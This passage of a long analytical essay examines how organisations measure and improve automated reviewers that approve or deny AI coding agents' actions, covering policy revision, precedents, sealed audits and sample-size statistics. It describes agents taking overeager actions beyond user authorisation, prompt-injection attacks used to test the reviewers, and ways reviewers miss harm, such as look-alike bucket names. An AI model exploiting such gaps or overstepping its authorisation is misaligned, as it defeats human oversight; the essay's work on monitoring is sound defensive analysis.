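Many disagreements can't be settled by a rule about a folder or a prefix, but a written policy can answer questions about what an instruction means, such as whether "clean up the repo" covers deleting old branches. Companies can replace the part of Codex's review policy that describes their own organisation, and individual users can supply a local policy if their company has not set one.

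OpenAI published a method for revising policies of this kind three years ago, for content moderation. In OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), the steps are:

1. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small set of examples according to it.
2. GPT-4 reads the guideline and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguities in the guideline and clarify it.
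4. They repeat the last two steps until they are satisfied.

OpenAI reported that this cut policy development from months to hours. Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator?* said that the technique was less effective than experienced moderators but more effective than lightly trained ones.

The third step distinguishes this from training on the experts' labels. If GPT-4 and an expert disagree about the branch deletion, the model may have misread the policy, the expert may have made a mistake, or the policy may not cover the case. Training assumes the expert was right, but here someone has to work out why they disagreed before anything changes.

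In 2023, OpenAI suggested that GPT-4's labels could be used to train a smaller model, which would put the policy back into the model's weights. It has since moved towards models that read the policy every time they make a decision. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, which anyone can download. A traditional safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and never reads the policy behind them, so engineers have to retrain it when the policy changes, whereas they can update gpt-oss-safeguard's policy by editing the policy text.

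OpenAI still put human judgments into the weights at an earlier stage, when it trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching experts' correct judgments on policy-labelling tasks. This kind of training seems to matter. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested whether models could match the correct labels under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of items, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. Rulings could therefore help teach a reviewer how to apply policies in general, while the content of each policy stays in writing.

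OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Few organisations will get that many labels from escalations, because agents rarely stop to ask, and many of the rulings would not be high quality.

### Six rounds of revision

Repeatedly editing a prompt can fail in much the same ways as training. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports six rounds of work on a language model that rated the code in 54 software directories from 1 to 5. After each round, Wahi compared the ratings with reference scores and changed the model's prompt.

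| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original) | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in server code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for leaks in interface code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

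Four rounds of better instructions did not help. The only clear gain came from the fifth change, which altered just the order of the judge's output. Wahi concludes that constraining a judge works better than advising it. Similarly, rewording the prompt did not fix the errors Anthropic's classifier made about consent.

The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The final version matched only three more directories than the original, and Wahi ran each version once. Human engineers had scored 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to agree with them scored the other 39, so most of the table measures agreement between two models.

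Wahi also found overfitting. A prompt tuned on 15 directories matched the human scores on 12 of them (80%), but matched only 28 of the full 54. That implies it matched about 16 of the other 39 (41%), although some of the drop could be due to the change from human to model scores.

In a system that reviewed contracts, a software bug caused an agreement to be labeled compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The system had correctly flagged the omission, but the wrong label made that flag count as an error, so the model that rewrote the system's prompt deleted the tax rules. In ordinary fine-tuning, one bad label among thousands would probably have had little effect. However, anyone who compared the old and new prompts could see that the rules were gone and put them back.

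Testing can catch harmful edits that review misses. In Wahi's pipeline, six prompt edits passed mechanical checks and a review by another model but made results worse. One cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The pipeline tested each new prompt before keeping it, so it reversed these edits.

Wahi suggests asking whether a new rule would still be correct if someone replaced every case in the evaluation set. "Agents may write to the build cache" passes this test if it reflects how the company manages its folders. "Allow uploads under 4 MB" fails if its only basis is that three overturned denials happened to involve small files.

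### Retrieving past rulings

If software stores rulings as precedents and retrieves them for similar requests, nobody has to state a general rule. Engineers can check which precedents the automated reviewer received and delete bad ones. But the reviewer decides whether an old case is similar enough to follow, so people have less control over which cases a ruling affects than they do with a written rule.

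The best evidence that precedents help comes from *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026), which tested JEV (the cheap judge discussed earlier) and Laya (an open-source alternative). Each model decided whether a message broke a rule and, if so, which one. It always received the full list of rules, and in one condition also the five most similar past decisions. The table shows how often each model chose exactly the right outcome.

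| Test | JEV, rules only | JEV, with precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, with precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Test set covering all the Reddit communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

JEV gained 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 percentage points. In the six large communities, precedents raised the share of violations for which JEV identified the right rule from 37.1% to 62.3%, and JEV still cleared compliant comments almost as often as before.

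Laya gained much less and got slightly worse in the six communities. In a separate test without written rules, Laya judged whether tweets were offensive. Precedents cut its accuracy from 74.5% to 52.9% because it began to flag far too many tweets. An organisation should therefore test precedents on its own reviewer before relying on them.

Another result suggests that JEV was partly copying similar past cases. Mazzoni and Failla removed Facebook's written policy and replaced the names of its rules with arbitrary codes, so JEV had little information except which past cases shared a code. It still chose the right outcome 52.5% of the time, slightly more than with the policy and the precedents together, though the comparison is tilted in its favor because it had to choose only among the rules in the retrieved cases. Copying similar cases works well if the old decisions were right, but a reviewer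 that copied the approvals of Anthropic's testers would let most of the dangerous commands through.

Precedents also can't replace the policy. On the wider Reddit test set, JEV's score rose from 53.6% to 58.3% when it could choose only "no rules broken" or a rule that appeared in the retrieved cases. But it named the right rule for only 26.5% of violations, down from 43.9%. The overall score could still rise because half of the comments broke no rules, so a model that cleared every comment would have scored 50%. An automated reviewer that relied only on precedents could similarly miss a kind of harm that no adjudicator has ruled on.

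The retrieved precedents may also conflict. For example, one adjudicator may have approved a push to a shared branch while another denied an almost identical one. The policy may have changed in between, the first user may have had authority that the second lacked, or one of the adjudicators may have been wrong. The reviewer can't tell which unless the record includes the policy in force, who decided and why. If the conflict remains, someone should withdraw one of the rulings or write a rule that distinguishes them. Mazzoni and Failla warn that precedents can reproduce past inconsistency, but they removed identical items with contradictory labels from most of their datasets, so their figures probably understate the problem.

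A user's one-off consent needs particular care because it covers only one event. Storing "This user allowed this push, once" as a precedent for similar pushes would create the general permission that Codex's override avoids.

### Rules made from unusual cases

Even a correct ruling can lead to a bad rule. Frederick Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), made this argument about common-law judges, who create rules for future cases while deciding the dispute in front of them. He argues that the dispute often misleads judges about how a rule will work, because it seems more typical than it is and because they want to decide it correctly. This contradicts the traditional view that a real dispute helps judges see how a rule will work.

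One of his examples is *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael*, in which the US Supreme Court set out a general approach to expert testimony. The expert blamed a tyre's design for its failure, although the tyre was bald and badly repaired. The Court produced a rule well suited to bogus experts, but it had no serious data on how common such experts were.

An engineer who writes rules for an automated reviewer can easily do the same. Suppose the reviewer blocks an upload to a storage bucket called `acme-backups-2`, and an adjudicator at a company called Acme correctly allows it. The engineer then adds a rule that buckets with "acme" in their names are safe. The rule is right about that bucket, but an attacker can create one called `acme-backups-3`, which the rule would also treat as safe.

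Schauer also points out that people may keep changing a rule that is right 99% of the time if they look only at the other 1%. Suppose a rule blocks 1,000 uploads, 990 of them correctly. Users complain about the 10 mistakes, so an engineer who reads only the complaints sees a rule that is always wrong. A revision that fixes all 10 mistakes but lets through 20 of the harmful uploads would look like a complete success to that engineer.

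Mistakes of this sort can last. In Schauer's account, people seldom go to court when an existing rule makes the outcome clear, even if the rule is bad, so judges get few chances to correct it. Similarly, once a rule allows an upload, nobody escalates that upload. The retrained reviewer kept passing harmful install scripts for the same reason, and turning the lesson into a written rule doesn't fix this.

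Schauer advises deciding early cases narrowly and waiting for more of them before making a general rule. He doesn't claim that people write better rules in the abstract, since imagined examples can mislead them too. Codex's single retry makes it possible to follow his advice, because the user can get on with their work while the organisation waits to see whether the same request keeps coming up.

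Emily Sherwin replied in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006) that judges already have a partial remedy, because looking for precedents and analogies makes them consider many cases instead of one. She accepts that following precedent too strictly can entrench errors. Her remedy would help the engineer at Acme if the earlier rulings included a denied upload to a look-alike bucket. But if all the rulings come from escalated cases, reading more of them won't reveal what the automated reviewer wrongly approves.

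The engineer could search the logs for every bucket the new rule would have allowed, including those in uploads that nobody escalated. That would show whether the rule is too broad for last month's traffic. The search would miss any bucket an attacker has yet to create, so someone still has to ask who can choose a bucket's name. Listing the exact buckets that Acme owns avoids this problem but requires updating the list whenever the company adds one.

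## Keeping rulings for audit only

The engineer at Acme can't tell whether the new bucket rule works by testing it on the ruling that prompted it, because the engineer wrote the rule to fit that ruling. The engineer could test it on other rulings that weren't used to write it. Under the audit-only design, people still decide cases, but the organisation uses every ruling only to measure the automated reviewer, not to improve it.

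### What the design forbids

Under this design, the organisation never uses rulings to train a reviewer, adjust its thresholds, set precedents or choose between prompts. A ruling still settles its own case, so if a user overrules a denial, the action goes ahead. The organisation can also act on the audit's overall result, for instance by withdrawing a reviewer that misses too much. But it can't show the engineers which cases the reviewer got wrong and ask them to fix those.

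The ban on using rulings to choose between prompts is easy to overlook, because choosing a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The EU's AI Act also separates tuning from independent testing. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines training data as the data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, validation data as the data used to evaluate the system and tune everything else, and testing data as the data used for an independent evaluation before release. Under these definitions, an organisation that tries three prompts on its rulings and keeps the best one has used the rulings as validation data.

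Abou Mrad and colleagues explain why this matters, using the example of AI judges that grade AI-written notes of medical visits. Suppose a note leaves out that the patient should seek emergency care if chest pain returns, but the judge passes it because its criteria don't cover follow-up instructions. If the team then keeps whichever prompt earns the highest scores, such omissions may become more common while the scores improve. The judge's scores are now shaping the system they were supposed to measure. In one study they cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge, but by only 13.1 according to a judge from another model family. The prompt also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

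Likewise, engineers who pick the reviewer that agrees most with adjudicators will tend to pick one that shares the adjudicators' mistakes.

Abou Mrad and colleagues want a change driven by a judge to be compared with the old version on a sealed test set, meaning cases that never informed development. The assessors should have had no part in building the judge or choosing the change, and should not know which version they are assessing or how the judge scored it. For an automated reviewer, auditors would get the proposed action, the transcript and the relevant files, but not the reviewer's verdict.

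A small example shows how a test set loses its independence. Suppose engineers try 20 prompts on 52 harmful actions, and every one of the prompts would miss 17% of such actions in the long run. If the prompts' mistakes were independent, the best of the 20 would on average miss only about 4 of the 52, or 8%. The engineers would choose that prompt and report 8%, and it would go on missing 17%. (Prompts for the same model tend to miss the same actions, so the real effect is probably smaller.)

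### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic's main test of dangerous behaviour consists of 52 real actions. In each, the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, and either an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. At launch, Anthropic reported that its classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. Most of the misses its engineers examined were the mistakes about consent described earlier, in which the classifier relied on a loose instruction or a past approval.

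With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Unlike rulings on the classifier's own denials, the set can include actions that the classifier would have passed, but only if somebody noticed them. If employees overlook dangerous commands nearly as often as the paid testers did, the set contains too few dangerous actions that look harmless to people.

This set isn't audit-only either, because Anthropic used it to tune the classifier's quick first pass, accepting false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary tool calls so that it would miss only 6.6% of the overeager actions. The slower second pass cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. The engineers also used the set to decide what the classifier should read. Including the agent's prose and tool outputs made the results worse. Showing only the tool calls gave the fewest misses, but it also blocked things that users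 had plainly requested. Because these choices were based on the same set, the classifier may miss somewhat more than 17% of 52 new actions of the same kind.

A later exercise came closer to a sealed test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them, and Apollo then tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had been given. The overall fall in the miss rate, from 12% to 7%, is weaker evidence because it combines results from the shared and hidden attacks.

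Apollo's hidden set was a true audit for that one round, but it measured resistance to invented attacks and contained no rulings on ordinary work. If Apollo hands over the hidden attacks that still succeed, Anthropic will need a new set for the next round.

OpenAI's evaluation has two parts. To test usability, it replayed requests that its employees had approved, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%, so this measures how rarely Auto-review holds up requests that employees approved. Employees may even have been wrong to approve some of the other 0.9%.

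To test safety, OpenAI relied heavily on synthetic cases, because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and, in the three attack categories they counted, 99.3% of actions prompted by hostile instructions. Across all attack categories, it denied 90.2%, mostly because it rated the remaining attacks as not serious enough, and the researchers often agreed. Whoever writes a synthetic case knows the right answer, but synthetic cases include only harms that someone thought of, and they can't be used to measure how often real harmful actions get through.

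It is unclear whether OpenAI's tests are audit-only. OpenAI wanted the results before it used Auto-review internally, which is a proper use of an audit. But it also concluded from its evaluations that more powerful models are better at detecting risk and understanding what users intend. If that finding influenced the choice of model, the cases served as validation data. OpenAI goes further towards feedback in its advice to customers, suggesting that they have Codex analyse stored review sessions before they change the policy.

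### The size of a random audit

None of these tests is a human audit of a random sample of the actions the reviewer approved. The rulings people already make can't replace such an audit, because they almost never concern approved actions.

Abou Mrad and colleagues make the same argument about judges that refer uncertain cases to clinicians. A judge can't refer a failure it doesn't detect, so people also have to review a random sample of the cases it didn't flag. Where disagreement between the judge and a clinician triggers further review, they recommend also reviewing a sample of the agreements, since both may have made the same error. In their example, five of 100 notes are unsafe. A judge that passes all five and wrongly flags five safe notes still agrees with clinicians on 90% of the notes.

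The size of a random audit depends on how small a rate of harm the organisation wants to rule out. Suppose auditors check *n* randomly chosen approvals and find nothing harmful. If a share *p* of all approvals is harmful, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the harmful share of approvals is about 3/*n*, an audit of *n* randomly chosen approvals has a 5% chance of finding no harmful ones. An organisation whose audit finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the harmful share is below about 3/*n*. To get that limit down to 0.1%, auditors must check 3,000 approvals and find none harmful.

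This limit holds only if auditors recognise every harmful action they see. If they recognise only a share *s*, the limit becomes 3/(*sn*), which is twice as high when they recognise half.

| Share of harmful actions that auditors spot | Limit after 3,000 clean cases | Clean cases needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 0.20% | 6,000 |
| 13.6% (the paid testers) | 0.73% | 22,000 |

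Better auditors are therefore very valuable. An organisation can estimate *s* by planting known dangerous commands in the audit queue, much as Anthropic's vendor did with the testers.

The limit applies to the share of approvals that are harmful, not the miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer approves. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 9,400 and caught 190 harmful ones. If at most 0.1% of the approved actions were harmful, the reviewer missed at most about 9, and the miss rate was at most about 5%. The true share of harmful approvals in that example was 0.5%, so an audit of 3,000 approvals would find about 15 harmful actions and give a usable estimate instead of a limit.

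Approvals are easy to collect, since agents produce 3,000 of them in about 42,000 actions at the rates in OpenAI's snapshot. The constraint is labour, because reviewing 3,000 cases at five minutes each takes a security engineer 250 hours.

The cases also have to be independent. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 scenarios ten times each to test whether hostile text could take over an agent. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. Dividing 3 by 720 gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the attack success rate. But ten attempts at the same scenario are similar, so for new scenarios of this kind it is safer to divide 3 by 72, which gives about 4%.

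Auditors can save time by checking risky-looking approvals more often than others, as long as every approval has a known chance of selection and the organisation weights each result by the inverse of that chance (inverse-propensity weighting). *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026) simulated this kind of sampling for a marketplace with imperfect classifiers and moderators. Targeted sampling made the estimates much less variable, but it could bias them noticeably when error rates or thresholds didn't suit the true rate of harm.

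### An AI auditor with a human correction

An organisation that can't afford 250 hours might have a language model audit the approvals and ask people to check only the model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct the result. People label a small set of cases that the model has also judged. From these, engineers estimate the model's sensitivity *q*₁ (here, the share of harmful actions it flags) and its specificity *q*₀ (the share of harmless ones it clears). If the model flags a share *f* of the approvals, then

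estimated harmful share = (*f* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

The top of the fraction removes the false alarms from the flagged share. The bottom allows for harmful actions that the model missed.

In simulations with 1,000 cases to evaluate and 200 human labels, Lee and colleagues found that their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the model's raw verdicts almost never did. The correction remains valid if harm is more common in the human-labelled set than in real traffic, so engineers can deliberately add harmful cases to that set. However, the model must make errors at the same rates in both. Escalated cases would therefore make a poor labelled set, because they are harder than ordinary approvals and the model would probably make more mistakes on them.

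The method suits common outcomes much better than rare ones. Suppose the model flags 2% of approvals and catches 90% of the harmful ones. The estimated harmful share is 1.1% if the model clears 99% of harmless actions, but 0.6% if it clears 98.5%. Labelling 200 harmless actions would measure the 99% rate only to within about 1.4 percentage points, so the data would also be compatible with no harmful approvals.

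Lee and colleagues compared this method with having people label a random sample of the same size. The AI helps most when about half of the cases are positive. By their formula, if 0.5% of approvals are harmful and the model's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be about 99.5% before the AI is worth using. None of the seven models they tested on a benchmark of chatbot comparisons was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier one. A reviewer's misses are rare, so an AI auditor is more useful for finding suspicious approvals for people to examine than for estimating how many misses there are.

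### The cost of leaving errors alone

Suppose the audit finds that the reviewer has been approving scripts that print API keys. Under the strict design, the engineers would learn only that the result was bad, and the reviewer would keep approving such scripts. The organisation can revoke the leaked keys without changing the reviewer, but it should also give the engineers the case, because it would be hard to justify letting a serious and known harm continue to protect a test set.

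An organisation that gives engineers the harmful approvals found in an audit should retire the whole audit batch and draw a new one. Suppose an audit of 3,000 approvals finds 15 harmful ones, and the organisation gives those 15 to the engineers and keeps the other 2,985 as its test set. The old reviewer would get a perfect score on that set, because it contains none of the reviewer's misses, although 0.5% of its approvals are harmful. The 15 cases can still be useful as a regression test, which checks whether old mistakes have come back.

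The design also gives up any benefit from training on the rulings. PINSIEVE's offline experiment suggests that this benefit can be substantial when the labels are good and engineers control their mixture. An organisation gives up a lot if its security engineers read every script, but little if its rulings are quick approvals by tired users, because training on those could easily make the reviewer worse.

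Most labels from a random audit are of little use for training, because nearly all of the 3,000 cases are harmless actions that the reviewer already handles correctly. But the 15 misses are errors that escalation would never have revealed.

### Whether people tune to the audit anyway

Even if engineers never see the audited cases, they learn something whenever a version of the reviewer fails. They change it and try again, and after enough attempts a version may pass by luck. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, compares the guarantees for a test set of *n* cases. If engineers fix all *k* models in advance, the possible error grows with √(log *k* / *n*). If they choose each model after seeing the previous results, it in effect grows with √(*k* / *n*), which is nearly five times as large for 100 models.

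One remedy is to release less information about the test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a program called Thresholdout that limits what engineers learn from each test. If a model does about as well on the test set as on the training data, the program reports only that. Otherwise, it returns the test score with random noise added. The paper also proves, more generally, that if engineers have received *k* bits of information about the test set, the chance of a misleading result on the next test is at most 2ᵏ times the chance for a single test fixed in advance, because there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories of what they have seen.

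In an audit, this principle determines how many more cases each extra attempt requires. Suppose a version passes if it lets through none of the harmful actions in a random sample, and the organisation wants at most a 5% chance of passing any version that lets harm through in 0.1% of actions. For one version, the sample needs 3,000 cases. If the engineers may submit up to ten versions, hear only "pass" or "fail" and stop at the first pass, it needs about 5,300. If they continue after a pass, more sequences of results are possible, and it needs about 9,900. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) uses the same principle to develop more refined tests that aim to require smaller samples. In the paper's experiments, these tests protected against overfitting and approved more of the acceptable changes than existing methods did.

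Reuse often does much less damage in practice than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions, in which entrants repeatedly checked their progress on one test set and were ranked at the end on a second set, used only once. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes a similar result for two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. When researchers built new test sets by the original procedures, scores generally fell, but the models that had done better on the old sets also did better on the new ones.

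These results weaken the objection but don't fully answer it. The image benchmarks have thousands of test cases, while an audit may contain only a few dozen harmful actions. A second test set labelled by the same process also can't show whether models have learned the labellers' mistakes, because both sets contain them. Learning those mistakes is the bigger danger for an automated reviewer, and only more accurate auditors can detect it.

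In 2022 guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discourages companies from testing on the same data repeatedly. A company that does reuse test data should draw its cases at random from a growing pool, limit how often it uses each one, log every access and show developers only summary results. The FDA also recommends reporting results separately for reused and new cases. A reviewer that does much better on the reused cases has probably been tuned to them.

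PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft from an international group of medicines inspectors that the European Commission has put out for consultation, would go further for AI in drug manufacturing. It would bar staff who have had access to a model's test data from training that model. A company too small to separate these roles would have to pair such a person with a colleague who has never had access. The draft would bar large language models from critical uses, so its rules aren't written for reviewers like Auto-review, but the staffing rule would suit them. A lone developer who both overrules denials and edits the reviewer's policy could not comply with it.

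### Dividing the rulings

Most organisations will want some feedback as well as an unbiased measurement. The simplest way to get both is to assign each case at random to training or audit before anyone rules on it. With 1,000 rulings a year, 700 might go to the engineers and 300 into a sealed set. If the reviewer agrees with adjudicators on 90% of the 300, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. Training may lose little from the smaller set, since CARF's model missed as few eligible articles with 500 expert notes as with 1,346.

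Each case must be assigned to training or audit before anyone rules on it. Otherwise, an engineer who sees an embarrassing mistake will want to fix it and will put the case in training, and the audit will make the automated reviewer look better than it is. Adjudicators shouldn't know the assignment either, because they may take more care over one group.

Near-duplicates can also make the audit unreliable. If an agent runs the same install script 40 times, about 28 runs will go to training and 12 to the audit, and the reviewer can pass the audit by memorising the script. *Annex 22* addresses a similar problem: it generally bars a physical object from the final test if the model trained on it. The organisation should therefore assign whole projects or users, rather than single actions, to either training or the audit. If all 1,000 rulings come from escalations, the organisation still needs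 to audit a random sample of approvals.

Another option is to use each audit once and then release it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends a similar practice for benchmark competitions, where organisers can keep several test sets and turn the old one into validation data after each round. Suppose auditors check a random batch of approvals in January, and the organisation uses the results to decide whether to keep the current reviewer. It then gives the whole batch to the engineers, who train a new version, and auditors test that version on a fresh batch in April. The engineers get labels on approved actions, but may wait up to three months for them.

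Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that rotating the cases doesn't preserve independence by itself. If the engineers test five candidates on the April batch and keep the best, its April score will be too high, just as the score of the best of 20 prompts was. The engineers should choose among the candidates on the January batch and test only the winner in April.

A third approach is to train only on rulings that later outcomes or a second panel have confirmed. Outcomes are the better check, but they can rarely confirm a denial, so a reviewer trained only on rulings confirmed by outcomes could become too lenient. The engineers would need to add denials verified another way, for instance by running the denied script in an isolated environment.

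As with majority votes, a second panel helps only if its members are usually right. If two adjudicators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they agree on 68% of cases, and 94% of those shared rulings are correct. But on dangerous commands like those in Anthropic's experiment, where each person catches 13.6%, two independent testers would agree about 77% of the time and be wrong in 98% of those agreements. Training labels confirmed by both testers would then be wrong more often than one person's rulings. The second panel therefore needs more information than the first, such as the full script, and enough time to read it. The audit should also keep cases where the panels disagree, because the automated reviewer will still have to decide similar ones.
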